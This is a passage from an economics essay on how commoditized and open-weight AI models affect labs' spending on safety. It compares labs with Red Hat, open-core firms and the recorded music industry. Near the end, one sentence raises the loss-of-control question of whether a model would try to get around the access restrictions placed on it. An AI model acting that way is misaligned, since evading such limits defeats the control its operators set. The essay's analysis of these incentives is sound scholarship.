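The provider also invests more when clients pay a flat subscription than when they pay by the token, because token fees discourage use and leave less to share. Competition among clients makes each one spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a safer service takes sales from rivals. But competition also reduces clients' profits, which can lower total spending.

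Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and analyzes lesser errors that more training data reliably reduces. The model is also a poor guide to third-party harm. A client who loses nothing from an accident will not pay to prevent it, and the provider cannot charge for preventing it, so in the model neither spends anything to raise safety above its starting level.

### When a free model is available

Tsoy discusses rival providers and open-weight models in an appendix, where the effect on a lab's safety spending is more complicated than a fall. A fall would be the natural inference from the model, because free weights seem bound to weaken a lab's bargaining power.

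Suppose the provider's model is worth $100 to a client that would otherwise use no AI, and the two split the gain equally. The provider earns $50 above its running costs. If a free model worth $80 to the client then appears, they have $20 to split, and the provider earns $10. Safety work that makes the provider's model worth $4 more to the client would bring the provider $2 in either case. In this bargaining model, competition from free weights therefore lowers the provider's fees but doesn't change its safety spending.

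This holds only while the provider stays in business. If clients can switch freely between providers, price competition eliminates the providers' profits, and they exit. Clients who run an open-weight model themselves must do all the additional safety training. Each client buys only what suits its own needs, and no provider does the work for everybody, so the total amount of safety training is generally lower. On this account, a lab maintains its safety spending as its margin shrinks and stops only when its fees no longer cover its bills.

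The original inference could still be right for a reason outside the model. A client with a decent free substitute may hold out longer for a better deal, which would reduce the provider's share as well as the amount to be shared. In the ten-client illustration, cutting the share from a half to a quarter would lower the provider's safety data from 6.25 units to about 1.6. Tsoy treats the share as fixed, so we would need evidence from outside the model to tell whether free weights have this effect.

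Klein and Leffler's result and Tsoy's seem to conflict, since a thinner margin removes a firm's reason for care in the first and barely matters in the second. The results differ because buyers know different things. In Tsoy's model, clients can see how much safety training the provider has done and pay for it in the fee. In Klein and Leffler's 1981 paper, buyers learn about quality only when it fails, so all they can do is threaten to leave. For AI, Tsoy's model probably describes everyday reliability better, because a travel agency can try out a chatbot for a month before signing. Klein and Leffler's model fits rare failures and security against theft, where a customer has to take the lab's word. Margins would then matter most for the safety work that customers find hardest to check.

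### Safeguards that bind only a lab's own users

Kannegieter (2025), in *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously*, raises a problem that larger safety budgets would not solve. The article appeared in March 2025, two months after the Chinese developer DeepSeek alarmed investors with models that seemed cheap to train. Kannegieter argues that however hard a lab works to prevent misuse, its rules affect only people who use its models. If someone can get similar performance from a model hosted in another country, the lab's restrictions do far less to limit what that person does. Self-regulation also gets harder, because every additional company able to build a strong model also has to agree to the rules.

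The argument about control over how the product is used is strongest for harm to third parties, because someone who wants help with a crime has good reason to look for a model that will give it. A travel agency that wants a reliable chatbot has no reason to look for a less reliable one, so a lab's work on preventing harm to customers keeps its value whatever other models are available.

How much a lab's restrictions achieve also depends on how far ahead its model is. Open models were 4 to 7 months behind in cyber ability, so a lab that refuses to help attackers could at best deny them the newest abilities for about that long, and only if the other leading labs also refuse. The delay can be useful if defenders use it to fix weaknesses, but it is much less than prevention.

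Commoditization may also weaken the motives of a lab that wants to do the right thing. Turning away a suspicious customer costs as much revenue as before but prevents less harm, because the customer goes elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the danger from existing models and other technologies. Every strong open model makes that standard easier to meet. The report warns that many small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one.

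Some safety measures can stay in a model when its weights are copied. For example, a developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this can stop people from retraining a model for harmful purposes ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove useful abilities. The developer of an open-weight model has to do this before release, because it cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded.

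### Reasons for care that do not need a margin

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a market failure, in which a product's price leaves out part of its cost to society. The incentive to prevent harm is weakest when the harm is spread among many people, arrives late or is hard to trace. Even so, according to the report, reputation, law and commercial interest currently push frontier companies towards deploying their models safely, and firms sometimes spend more on safety than a simple profit calculation would justify.

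Business customers dislike embarrassment, so a lab that can show its model is reliable may win their contracts even when a free alternative exists. Independent tests would help, because Klein and Leffler found that the higher the quality buyers can verify before they pay, the smaller the premium needed to keep a seller honest. Many customers also buy model output continuously and can leave within days, which limits what a lab can gain from lowering quality before they react. These incentives apply to harm to customers, and extend to other harms only if buyers care about them.

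Labs may also fear a disaster that would turn the public and governments against the whole industry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the views of 272 experts, includes a comment that developers would want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power station. Another comment was that competition would probably push firms to release models even when they understood internally that very large harms were likely. Both can be true because backlash against an industry falls on all its members. Klein and Leffler make the same point about goods whose maker buyers cannot identify. A firm that lowers the quality of such goods bears only part of the damage, so it has less reason to keep quality up. The expert study also includes a suggestion that developers could form a mutual insurance company, owned by its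 policyholders, and police one another through it.

Founders and staff may care about safety for its own sake, a motive Klein and Leffler deliberately assumed away. Anthropic, for example, gives up revenue when it enforces its usage policy. But if careless rivals sell at $8 and buyers cannot tell the difference, a firm that insists on spending $10 loses $2 on every customer, and can continue only as long as its investors tolerate the losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers' incentives probably favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety, and that start-ups feel pressure to survive even when their valuations are high. It cites OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping future superhuman systems under control.

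Governance can turn good intentions into rules that are harder to abandon when profits fall. Several labs have published frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards if a model crosses a threshold, such as being able to help a novice build a biological weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that new models had crossed such a threshold. That is some evidence that the frameworks affect behaviour. But labs can rewrite their own frameworks, there is no standard outside audit of compliance, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly.

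Of the forces considered here, only law can make care worth its cost even at a commodity price. Suppose the firm in the earlier example must pay a fine in the year someone discovers its careless work. At a price of $10, care is worth its cost if the chance of discovery times the fine is at least $2. If every lapse is discovered, a fine of $2 per customer is enough. If only one in fifty is, the fine must be $100 per customer, ten times what the customer pays in a year, and a firm without a margin might go bankrupt before paying it. Compulsory insurance could reduce that problem, because an insurer collects its premium every year and has its own money at risk. The insurance paper predicts that insurers will require minimum safety measures in return for cover.

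In Tsoy's model, making labs share the liability that their clients already bear changes neither safety spending nor profits, because the labs charge higher fees. New liability makes accidents more expensive for labs but also lowers the profits that pay for safety work. The first effect is larger if training can remove most accidents. A minimum standard raises spending directly, though one that is too strict may drive a lab out of the market.

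Some recent rules mainly make failures more visible. California's SB 53 requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents, and a European Union code of practice, published in 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, covers testing and the reporting of serious incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* said it was too early to tell whether such rules reduce harm. It also found that AI harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and that responsibility is split among developers, application builders and users. It remains unclear who should be responsible for damage caused by an open-weight model that somebody has downloaded and altered.

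## Selling services around free software

A company that downloads free software has no supplier to hold responsible when the software fails. Many companies will pay to have one, and firms have long earned money by selling that assurance for code that anyone may copy. Red Hat, an American company founded in 1993, did this on the largest scale. Most of its programs were open source, meaning anyone could read, change and redistribute the code, yet its revenue reached $3.4 billion in the year to February 2019.

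### What Red Hat sold

Red Hat's main product is Red Hat Enterprise Linux, a version of the Linux operating system for companies' servers. Volunteers and employees of many firms write the components, which change constantly. A bank that uses them to process payments wants them to stay the same. Red Hat picks a set of versions, makes them work together, tests the result and keeps it stable for years. When a security hole is found, Red Hat's engineers adapt the fix to the old version, so the bank can close the hole without replacing everything else.

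Certification is part of what Red Hat sells, and copying the code does not reproduce it. Red Hat's *Annual Report Fiscal 2019* (2019) lists hardware makers such as Dell and Lenovo, and software companies such as SAP, that test their products with Red Hat's system or certify them for it. A free copy would probably run SAP's software just as well, but SAP might decline to help if something broke.

Subscribers can also get technical support at any hour, with a response within one hour on some contracts. The subscription includes some protection against claims that the software infringes another company's intellectual property. A customer who stops paying may keep the open-source code but loses the fixes and the support.

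Customers can do this work themselves, which limits the price. Suppose a subscription costs $800 per server a year, and two engineers who together cost $300,000 a year could track and test the updates instead. A company with 50 servers would pay $40,000 for subscriptions, less than the engineers cost. A company with 500 servers would pay $400,000, so it would save money by hiring the engineers. Red Hat spreads the cost of testing over all its customers' servers, and only the largest users, such as cloud companies with millions of servers, can match that scale.

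Subscriptions brought in $2.95 billion of the year's revenue, and training and consulting $413 million. The gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supplying customers, was 85.2 percent. Selling, software development and administration took about 70 percent of revenue, leaving about 15 percent, or $512 million, as operating profit (Red Hat, 2019). The gross margin had been 85.3 percent two years earlier, and Red Hat attributed the small fall to the growing share of training and consulting.

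Red Hat's revenue grew about 17 percent a year over the five years after fiscal 2014, when it was $1.53 billion (Red Hat 2014). IBM agreed in October 2018 to buy the company for $190 a share, compared with a market price of $147.73 at the end of August. Converge Digest gives the total as $34 billion, about ten times annual revenue and 66 times operating profit. IBM was paying for expected growth, including in newer cloud products, so the price overstates what support for a free operating system could earn. Few other companies that relied on support for free code came close to Red Hat's size.

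### The free rebuilds

Because Red Hat published its source code, others could compile it, remove the trademarks and give away a nearly identical system. The best known rebuild was CentOS, which Red Hat itself sponsored. A company could learn the system on CentOS and buy subscriptions for its critical machines.

In December 2020 Red Hat announced that updates to CentOS Linux 8 would stop at the end of 2021, instead of in 2029 as users had expected. It shifted its work to CentOS Stream, which receives changes shortly before Red Hat's paid system does. Within months two replacements appeared, AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux, which was started by a co-founder of CentOS. In June 2023 Red Hat stopped publishing the exact source code of its paid system to the general public. Customers still received the code and had the right under open-source licences to share it, but Red Hat's terms let the company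 end the subscription of a customer who did.

AlmaLinux then settled for a system compatible with Red Hat's rather than a line-for-line copy. Red Hat had made copying harder, but Rocky Linux found other ways to obtain the code, and its main sponsor joined Oracle and SUSE, two of Red Hat's competitors, to publish a shared version.

It is hard to tell whether either move brought in revenue, because IBM reports Red Hat's growth but does not publish separate accounts for it. The free copies seem to have done limited damage before then, since Red Hat's revenue more than doubled between 2014 and 2019, while it was sponsoring the most popular copy.

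### Open core

Some firms sell extra software as well as support. In the open-core model, the basic program is free and the company charges for an edition with more features. HashiCorp gave away Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers automatically, and sold versions with features that large organisations want, such as access controls and records of who changed what. Programmers adopt the free program without asking anyone, and their employer pays when managers need the extra features.

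Gross margins can match Red Hat's. GitLab, whose software stores and tests programmers' code, had revenue of $759 million and a gross margin of 89 percent in the year to January 2025, though it made an operating loss.

A firm that sells a paid edition of free software must decide which features to leave out of the free one. If the free edition does too much, few users upgrade, and if it does too little, they go elsewhere or write the missing feature themselves. The extras that sell well are often security features, because large companies must have them, so smaller users may go without protection that would cost the vendor almost nothing to provide. A lab that gave away its weights and sold monitoring tools would have the same incentive to reserve safeguards for paying customers, and users who didn't pay would run the model without them.

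### When cloud companies sell the same code

A support contract is worth most to customers who run the software themselves, but cloud companies began running it for them. In 2015, Amazon Web Services began offering Elasticsearch, a program for searching large stores of data, as a hosted service. Customers paid Amazon to install, update and repair the software. The company Elastic had written most of the code, but the software's licence let Amazon sell this service without paying Elastic.

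Four companies responded by changing their licences. MongoDB, which makes a database, wrote a licence requiring anyone who sold the database as a service to publish all the software used to run that service, which no large cloud company was likely to do. Elastic and Redis, whose database keeps its data in memory for speed, each later let users choose between MongoDB's licence and its own. HashiCorp's new licence banned competing commercial uses of each version for four years, after which that version became open source.

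| Company | Change | Main free or cloud rival | What the company did later | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | October 2018 | AWS's DocumentDB, which imitates its interface | Kept the new licence | $267m in the year to January 2019; $2.0bn in the year to January 2025 |
| Elastic | January 2021 | OpenSearch, a fork led by AWS | Added an open-source option in August 2024 | $608m in the year to April 2021; $1.48bn in the year to April 2025 |
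| HashiCorp | August 2023 | OpenTofu, a fork of Terraform | Kept the new licence and sold itself to IBM for $6.4bn | $476m in the year to January 2023; $583m in the year to January 2024 |
| Redis | March 2024 | Valkey, a fork backed by AWS, Google and Oracle | Added an open-source option in May 2025 | Private company, no published accounts |

A fork is a separate version that others develop from a copy of the code. The new licences covered only later releases, so anyone could fork the last open-source release. AWS had the engineers and customers to maintain OpenSearch, and Valkey gained several large sponsors within days.

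Elastic and Redis later added an open-source licence that requires companies hosting the program to publish their changes to it, but not the rest of their systems. Neither firm restored the permissive terms it had dropped, and the forks continued.

The revenue figures don't show whether the licence changes were profitable. MongoDB's sales grew 58 percent in the fiscal year after its change, and much of the later growth came from its own hosted service, which rose from about a third of revenue to about 70 percent. But it still had a net loss of $129 million in the year to January 2025. Elastic's revenue grew 42 percent in both the year of its change and the year after, then 24, 19 and 17 percent in the next three years, when many other cloud businesses also slowed. HashiCorp's growth fell from 48 to 23 percent, but the slowdown had begun before it changed its licence.

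An open-weight developer that stopped publishing its models would be in a stronger position than Elastic was. Programmers can improve a fork of a search engine a little at a time. Users could keep and adapt the last open weights, but they would need expensive new training to keep up with the frontier. The developer would have more difficulty while it was still publishing, because any host could sell the model without paying for its development.

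### Engineers in the client's office

Frontier labs have begun selling services too, mainly through forward deployed engineers, who work inside a client's organisation and connect a model to its records and software. In May 2026, OpenAI launched a majority-owned subsidiary for this work, the OpenAI Deployment Company, with more than $4 billion from investors and partners (OpenAI, 2026). It also agreed to buy the consultancy Tomoro, which would supply about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. A typical job begins with a study of where AI could create the most value. The client and the engineers then choose a few processes, and the engineers build, test and install systems for them. A week before OpenAI's launch, Anthropic announced a services company with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs.

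Anthropic is also paying to train engineers it doesn't employ. It has committed $100 million to training 10,000 of them by the end of 2027, or $10,000 each (Anthropic, *Claude Frontier Academy*, 2026). The first groups come from consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte and from clients such as Morgan Stanley and the drug company Novo Nordisk. Each nominee must be an experienced software engineer with a specific Claude project to lead at their own organisation (Millward, *Anthropic Invests $100M Into Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency*, 2026). The 12-week programme starts with three days of simulated projects and a graded test on the fourth.

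The trainees' employers will keep whatever they charge for this work. Anthropic gains if the projects use Claude, and Peterson presumes the company hopes to recover some of the money that way. The spending equals about 0.6 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The training is an imperfect way to tie clients to Claude, since an engineer who has learned to connect one model to a bank's records could probably connect another.

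Narayanan and Kapur point to IBM as a company that successfully moved into services as hardware became a commodity, and eventually sold its personal-computer business. Telecom companies tried and failed to move beyond carrying other firms' data. The essay describes deployment work as an attempt to earn money from transforming workplaces. That income could shrink once the transformation is complete, whereas a Red Hat customer needs security fixes for as long as it runs the system.

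### What labour does to the margin

The work also costs more to supply than software. Anthropic's *Manager of Forward Deployed Engineering* (2026), a London job advertisement, offered £255,000 to £325,000 a year. A firm that bills for engineers' time has to hire more engineers to sell more hours, whereas Red Hat could sell another subscription to a system it had already tested.

Narayanan and Kapur say that enterprise software companies have kept gross margins of 75 percent or more for decades. Accenture, one of the largest consultancies, has a gross margin of about 32 percent. Its operating margin is close to the 15 percent that Red Hat earned, so consulting isn't necessarily a worse business for shareholders. But Red Hat had 70 cents of each dollar of revenue to spend on selling, development and administration, while Accenture has less than 20. Research that benefits every customer has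 to be funded from that money.

Selling services can raise a lab's profit while lowering its margin. In a hypothetical $10 million project, the client spends $2 million on model output at a 60 percent margin and $8 million on engineers at a 20 percent margin. If the lab sells only the output, it earns $1.2 million. If it also supplies the engineers, it earns $2.8 million, but its overall margin falls to 28 percent. If free models then push the price of output down to its cost, the lab still earns $1.6 million from the engineers.

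That $1.6 million could also shrink. Thousands of consultants can do deployment work, and Anthropic's academy will add more, so by Teece's argument competition should drive down the price of that work too. AI could make each engineer far more productive, but rival consultancies could use the same tools, and clients might receive much of the saving.

Peterson uses Accenture to compare the likely size of a services business with what investors expect. Accenture generated $10.9 billion of cash in its 2025 fiscal year after paying for property and equipment. That is about 3 percent of the annual cash that either OpenAI or Anthropic would need to generate in ten years to justify its early-2026 valuation.

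OpenAI appears to have taken on some of the risk. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, reports that the funding round valued the Deployment Company at $14 billion and that OpenAI promised outside investors a return of at least 17.5 percent, with a cap on their profits. If the business earns less than expected, OpenAI may have to make up the difference.

### The safety work that clients buy

Service contracts give a lab a stronger reason to prevent harm to its customers. An engineer who works beside the client's staff soon learns when a system gives wrong answers, and both sides know who built it. Anthropic's trainees learn to build on company data and take a project through the company's security reviews. Clients can pay for this work even if the model is free, just as Red Hat's customers paid for testing rather than code.

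However, much of this work has to be repeated for each client. Checking that a bank's assistant cannot open the wrong accounts does little for a hospital. This repetition resembles the duplicated spending in Tsoy's model.

Long contracts also weaken customers' threat to leave. Red Hat usually sold subscriptions for one or three years, and by February 2019 it had $4.1 billion of signed business not yet counted as revenue, which was more than its annual revenue. Those contracts made its income steadier, but a customer who discovers careless work in the first year of a three-year contract may have to wait until renewal to leave, unless the contract lets it claim damages or end early.

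Clients have much less reason to pay for research that improves the weights for everybody. Suppose a $20 million project would make an open-weight model safer, and the improvement would be worth $1 million to each of the 200 companies that use the model. If the developer has service contracts with ten of them, it would lose money on the project even if those clients paid the full $10 million that the improvement is worth to them. The other 190 would get the improvement free. A lab that sold access to all 200 and received half the value would collect $100 million.

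Red Hat paid for shared work, including contributions to Linux that its competitors could use. It needed much of that work for its own subscribers, and its high gross margin helped to fund it. Many other companies also contributed, but the security of widely used open-source code was still often underfunded. A lab that relied on consulting margins would have less to spend on shared work.

A service contract addresses harm to outsiders only if the client expects to pay for that harm. A bank that could be fined for unfair lending decisions will pay engineers to test for them. No client's contract addresses fraud by a stranger who downloads the weights. Engineers can restrict and log what a model does on the client's systems, but the client may remove the restrictions after the engineers leave.

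Selling services could reduce what a lab loses by delaying a new model. Red Hat's customers valued stability enough to buy add-ons that extended support for older versions by up to two years. A lab that earned its money from similar maintenance would lose little by testing a new model for another month. But OpenAI offers clients systems designed to improve as new models arrive, so its services may add to the pressure for quick releases.

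How the client pays also affects a lab's safety incentives. Narayanan and Kapur discuss charging for results, such as a fee for each customer complaint the AI resolves. They think this is unlikely in the short term because labs cannot yet measure their clients' business processes well enough, and a poor measure might reward a vendor for closing complaints without fixing anything. Deployed engineers could help build better measures, but even a good measure would cover only results the client notices, which excludes most rare failures.

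The same limit applies to loss of control. A company has good reason to pay an engineer to restrict which of its systems an AI agent can enter. But no single client has much reason to pay for research on whether the model would try to get around those restrictions, because that research would benefit every company that runs the model.

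## Owning what customers need besides the copy

Any company that can hire engineers can sell support for free software. Fewer can compete with a firm that owns something scarce that customers need in order to use the free product, and that firm can charge for it even when the product costs nothing. A firm that supplies both the product and its scarce complement is integrated.

Recorded music is the best-documented case. After 1999 anyone could get songs for free, and over the next 25 years money came from music players, convenient services and live concerts. The record companies owned none of these when the copying began.

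### What recorded music lost and regained

Record companies and artists took in about $22 billion worldwide in 1999, the year Napster opened. By 2014 revenue had fallen to $13.0 billion, according to Statista (2024), which uses figures from IFPI, the record industry's trade body. Revenue then grew for eleven years, reaching $31.7 billion in 2025, according to IFPI's *Global Music Report 2026* (2026). IFPI recalculates past years at current exchange rates, so its older reports give different totals, such as $14 billion for 2014. American consumer prices nearly doubled between 1999 and 2025, so after inflation the industry still earned about a quarter less in 2025 than in 1999.

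Economists disagree about how much of the fall file sharing caused. Popular albums have many downloads and many sales, so comparing the two doesn't show whether downloads reduce sales. In *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales*, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2007) used German school holidays, which should affect how much Americans downloaded but not how much music they wanted to buy. Students in Germany supplied many of the files that Americans downloaded in 2002, so when the students were at home, Americans found more files and got them faster. The economists used 17 weeks of logs from two file-sharing servers to test whether an album's American sales fell when its downloads rose for this reason. They found no clear fall and concluded that file sharing had cut sales by at most 3 percent, less than a third of the decline in 2002.

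The economist Stan Liebowitz calculated that a typical German holiday changed the supply of files to Americans by only 0.14 percent, too little to test anything. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2016), in *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited*, reply that this calculation ignored German students under 12 and over 17 and relied on a survey question that people probably took to include copying their own CDs. Germans made up 13.5 percent of the users in their data, close to the 12.6 percent that a monitoring company recorded on another network.

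Liebowitz (2016), in *How much of the decline in sound recording sales is due to file-sharing?*, also converted the rest of the literature's estimates into the share of the sales decline that file sharing explains. For example, if a study finds that file sharing reduced sales by 10 percent, and sales fell by 10 percent over the same period, file sharing explains the whole decline. Converted this way, most studies imply that file sharing could account for the entire fall up to about 2005.

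Liebowitz probably has the stronger argument about those early years. Most other studies reach similar conclusions, and the holiday test follows each album from week to week, so it would miss people who stopped buying music altogether because they had got used to having it free. Neither side can say much about the later fall in sales. CultureCase (2016), a digest of research from King's College London, notes that most of the data comes from before 2005, and that the 2008 recession and legal digital services affected sales after that.

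A shortage of free copies probably did not cause the recovery. According to Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf, the volume of material people obtained through file sharing rose by more than 40 percent between 2008 and 2014.

### The player

Apple opened its iTunes store in April 2003, selling songs for 99 cents and passing about 70 cents of that to the record company. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, wrote in February 2007 that customers had bought 2 billion songs and 90 million iPods by the end of 2006. Apple had therefore kept about $600 million from the songs, before card fees and the cost of running the store, while the iPods had brought in about $17 billion.

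Customers had bought 22 songs from Apple's store for each iPod, and the most popular model held 1,000. Jobs estimated that less than 3 percent of the music on the average player came from the store. The rest came from customers' own CDs and from file sharing. Free copies made the iPod more useful, and Apple profited because it sold the player people wanted.

Record companies earned 70 cents a song on a small fraction of the music their customers carried around. Selling songs individually also cost them money, because someone who would once have paid $15 for a CD could now buy the two songs she liked for $1.98. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf consider new formats an important and understudied influence on demand.

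Music players stopped being scarce as phones replaced them. iPod sales peaked in Apple's 2008 fiscal year, and Apple kept its position only because it also made one of those phones.

### The convenient service

Streaming services offer nearly every popular recording for a monthly fee. In 2025, 837 million people used paid subscriptions, which supplied 52.4 percent of recorded music revenue. That is about $20 a year per user for record companies and artists, an average held down by family plans and lower prices in poorer countries. Spotify, the largest service, grew from 15 million subscribers around 2015 to 263 million in 2024, according to WIPO's *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry*.

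Spotify pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to the owners of recordings and songs, in proportion to their share of listening. If a million subscribers pay $12 a month, the owners receive about $8 million a month, and a singer whose songs make up 0.1 percent of all plays brings in $8,000. Most of that goes to her record company, which pays her under her contract, and the rest goes to the songwriters and their publishers. At the three biggest record companies, artists received 35.5 percent of revenue in 2024, up from 31.0 percent in 2016, according to IFPI.

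Spotify's gross margin barely changed as it grew because its largest cost, royalties, rose about as fast as its revenue. Between 2018 and 2023 its revenue grew to about two and a half times its starting level, but its gross margin stayed between 25 and 27 percent, and it made an operating loss in five of the six years. Red Hat's gross margin was 85 percent because it owed nobody a share of each subscription.

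Spotify could not easily bargain for a larger share. It would lose customers without Universal's recordings, while Universal could reach the same listeners through Apple, Amazon or Google. Those three sold nearly the same songs at nearly the same price and did not need to profit from them. Spotify's American price stayed at $9.99 a month from 2011 until July 2023, when inflation had cut its real value by about a quarter. Its margin improved after it raised prices, cut staff and earned more from other products. In 2024 its gross margin reached 30 percent and it made its first annual net profit, €1.1 billion.

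Teece's argument explains most of this. Many companies could build a convenient service, but only a few owned the recordings. Copyright, backed by the industry's lawsuits against illegal services, kept the catalogue scarce among legal ones, so the catalogue's owners took most of the money.

Open-weight models have no equivalent of the record companies' catalogue, because a company that hosts one usually owes its developer little or nothing. The scarce input is computing power, so chip and cloud companies are in the position that record companies hold in streaming. Anthropic's computing bill, including research, was 58 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, not far below the share that Spotify pays out. But a lab can reduce the computing that each answer needs, while Spotify had no similar way to use less music per play.

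### The concert

In 2002 the singer David Bowie predicted that music would become "like running water or electricity" and advised musicians to prepare to tour a lot. The economist Alan Krueger hypothesized that musicians had a reason to keep tickets cheap as long as concerts helped sell albums, and would charge whatever the concert was worth once albums earned less. The average price of an American concert ticket rose by 82 percent between 1996 and 2003, while consumer prices rose by 17 percent. But the increase began about three years before Napster, so file sharing cannot be the whole explanation.

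In *Supply Responses to Digital Distribution* (2012), Julie Mortimer, Chris Nosko and Alan Sorensen studied album sales and concerts from 1995 to 2004. They found that album sales fell sharply after large-scale file sharing began, but lesser-known artists earned more from concerts. The likely reason is that people who would never have bought an unknown band's album could now hear it free, and some then paid to see the band. The biggest artists' concert revenue hardly changed, presumably because most potential fans already knew them.

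The Technology Policy Institute's *Research Roundup* calls these conclusions somewhat shaky because the study used little data on actual file sharing. The study mostly inferred the effect from statistical patterns in sales and concerts, which other changes in those years could have influenced. Even if the study is right, the gains were small in absolute terms because lesser-known artists had little concert income to begin with. By Krueger's count, the top 1 percent of artists took 56 percent of concert revenue in 2003, up from 26 percent in 1982.

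Record companies gained less than either group, since their usual contracts left touring income to the artist. EMI, by then purely a music company, tried to change this in 2002 by signing the singer Robbie Williams to a contract, reportedly worth £80 million, that gave it a share of his touring and merchandise income. Other companies followed with similar contracts, mainly for new artists, who had less power to refuse. An industry can therefore replace some of its lost income while little of it goes to the firms that paid for the original product.

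### Charging the first buyer for the copies

Liebowitz's *Copying and Indirect Appropriability* (1985), a study of academic journals, describes a subtler way of earning from copies. A journal is worth more to a library if readers can photocopy its articles. Suppose 100 readers would each pay $3 a year for copies from one journal. A library acting for them would pay up to $300, while a professor subscribing for herself might pay $40. If the publisher charges everyone $40, it loses money when professors cancel and use the library's copy. If it charges libraries $300 instead, the subscription price includes what readers would pay for the photocopies.

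Liebowitz called this indirect appropriability. He found that few publishers charged libraries more than individuals before photocopiers spread. The practice later became common, and the price gap was wider for the journals people copied most.

The method works only if the seller can tell which buyers will supply the copies, and if those buyers value the copying enough to pay for it. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf cited the idea in a 2004 draft of their study, since easier sharing could in principle raise what people would pay for an original. But a record company could not identify the customer whose CD would supply a million strangers, and that customer would not have paid extra, because the strangers gave her nothing in return.

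A lab has the same difficulty with distillation, because a customer collecting answers to train a rival model can look like any other heavy user and pays the same price per token. Cloud companies that host open-weight models are more like libraries. They are few and easy to identify, and they earn money from thousands of users. A court filing made public in 2025 showed that Meta received a share of revenue from companies that hosted its Llama models. A developer can collect such a share only if its licence requires payment and the hosts have no equally good model without such terms.

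### Why a company gives its product away

A company that owns something scarce that customers need in order to use a product may earn the most by giving the product away. Suppose a company owns an AI model and also the only data centres that can run it, and earns a $5 margin on every hour of computing it sells. If it also charges $2 an hour for the model, customers buy 10 million hours and it earns $70 million. If the model is free, customers buy 18 million hours and it earns $90 million.

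Now suppose the company owns only 30 percent of the data centres, and customers of the model spread their computing over all of them. Charging $2 brings in $35 million, with $20 million from the model and $15 million from computing. Giving the model away brings in $27 million, because most of the extra computing sales go to competitors. A company with a small share of the complement should therefore charge for its model if it can. But if equally good free models already exist, nobody will pay the $2, and the company gives up nothing by publishing its own.

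A free product can also weaken a rival that has to charge for its own, or keep that rival from controlling the market. Google gave phone makers the Android operating system and earned money from searches and app purchases on the phones.

### Who publishes free models, and what they sell

Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models and also charges customers for hosting and running them on Alibaba Cloud (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*). By August 2026, developers had published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Other cloud companies can host Qwen too, so Alibaba earns money on only part of the computing demand its models create. But when Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, in September 2025, customers could use it only through Alibaba's own services.

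Nvidia benefits from almost any free model, whoever trains it, because its chips run most of them. It also publishes its own models, called Nemotron. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia had revenue of $130.5 billion and a gross margin of 75 percent, far above what a seller of commodity hardware could earn.

Nvidia in turn depends on the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite SemiAnalysis projections that AI chips will take 60 percent of the output of one of TSMC's advanced processes in 2026, up from 9 percent in 2025. They write that the labs' customers can switch instantly, while the labs' suppliers each dominate their own field. They expect most of the profit to go to the chip industry and to the companies best at reorganising work around AI. Free models strengthen this argument by limiting what labs can charge.

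Amazon rents out computing and runs a marketplace where its cloud customers can buy access to other companies' models, so it earns something whichever model they choose. Peterson reports that 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue passed through such marketplaces, and that the cloud companies kept about 16 percent of those sales. Apple kept nearly twice that share of each song sale. But Amazon also sells Anthropic computing and owns some of its shares, so it can profit from Claude in three ways without having trained it.

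Meta had less to sell alongside its models. It made Llama weights widely available through 2025, although it had no large cloud business to profit from their use. Its scarce asset was the audience of its own apps. Free weights let outsiders improve models that Meta could then use itself, and made Meta less likely to depend on a competitor's models. In April 2026, however, Meta introduced Muse Spark through its own apps and a developer interface, without downloadable weights, as Xu and colleagues note. In the data-centre example, a company with a small share of the computing charges as soon as it has a model that buyers will pay for, and Meta's change fits that pattern. The timing does not prove the motive, since fear of misuse or of helping rivals would have led to the same decision.

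Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data from Hugging Face to study why developers publish model weights. They estimated that the short-term benefits of openness covered less than half of its costs. They attribute the rest to expected future benefits, because outsiders who adapt a model produce knowledge that helps its owner improve the next version. But their method assumes that each developer chose the degree of openness that was best for it, so it can't distinguish a developer that values long-term benefits from one that misjudged the benefits. Meta's retreat from openness suggests that it came to value the long-term benefits less.

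Xu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for such reversals. Publishing tools and documentation makes a developer's model easier to adapt, but some of that knowledge also helps customers adapt a rival's. In their analysis, a developer that expects to lose a customer anyway opens fully and charges a high fee while it can. If the customer's experience with the model makes the customer worth keeping, the developer becomes less open to discourage them from leaving. If that experience is very valuable, the developer can open up again and charge less. A law requiring full openness could therefore backfire, because a developer that could not keep its customers would raise its fee at once.

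### How a 2024 forecast has held up

*Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2024) applied Teece's framework to AI. It forecast that patents and secrecy would not keep competitors out for long, but that a few large firms would dominate anyway because they controlled the complements. The six it listed were computing power, the capacity to serve a model to many users, non-public training data, benchmarks, safety and governance procedures, and user feedback. It also forecast that newcomers would mostly build applications on top of the big firms' models, as app developers do on smartphones.

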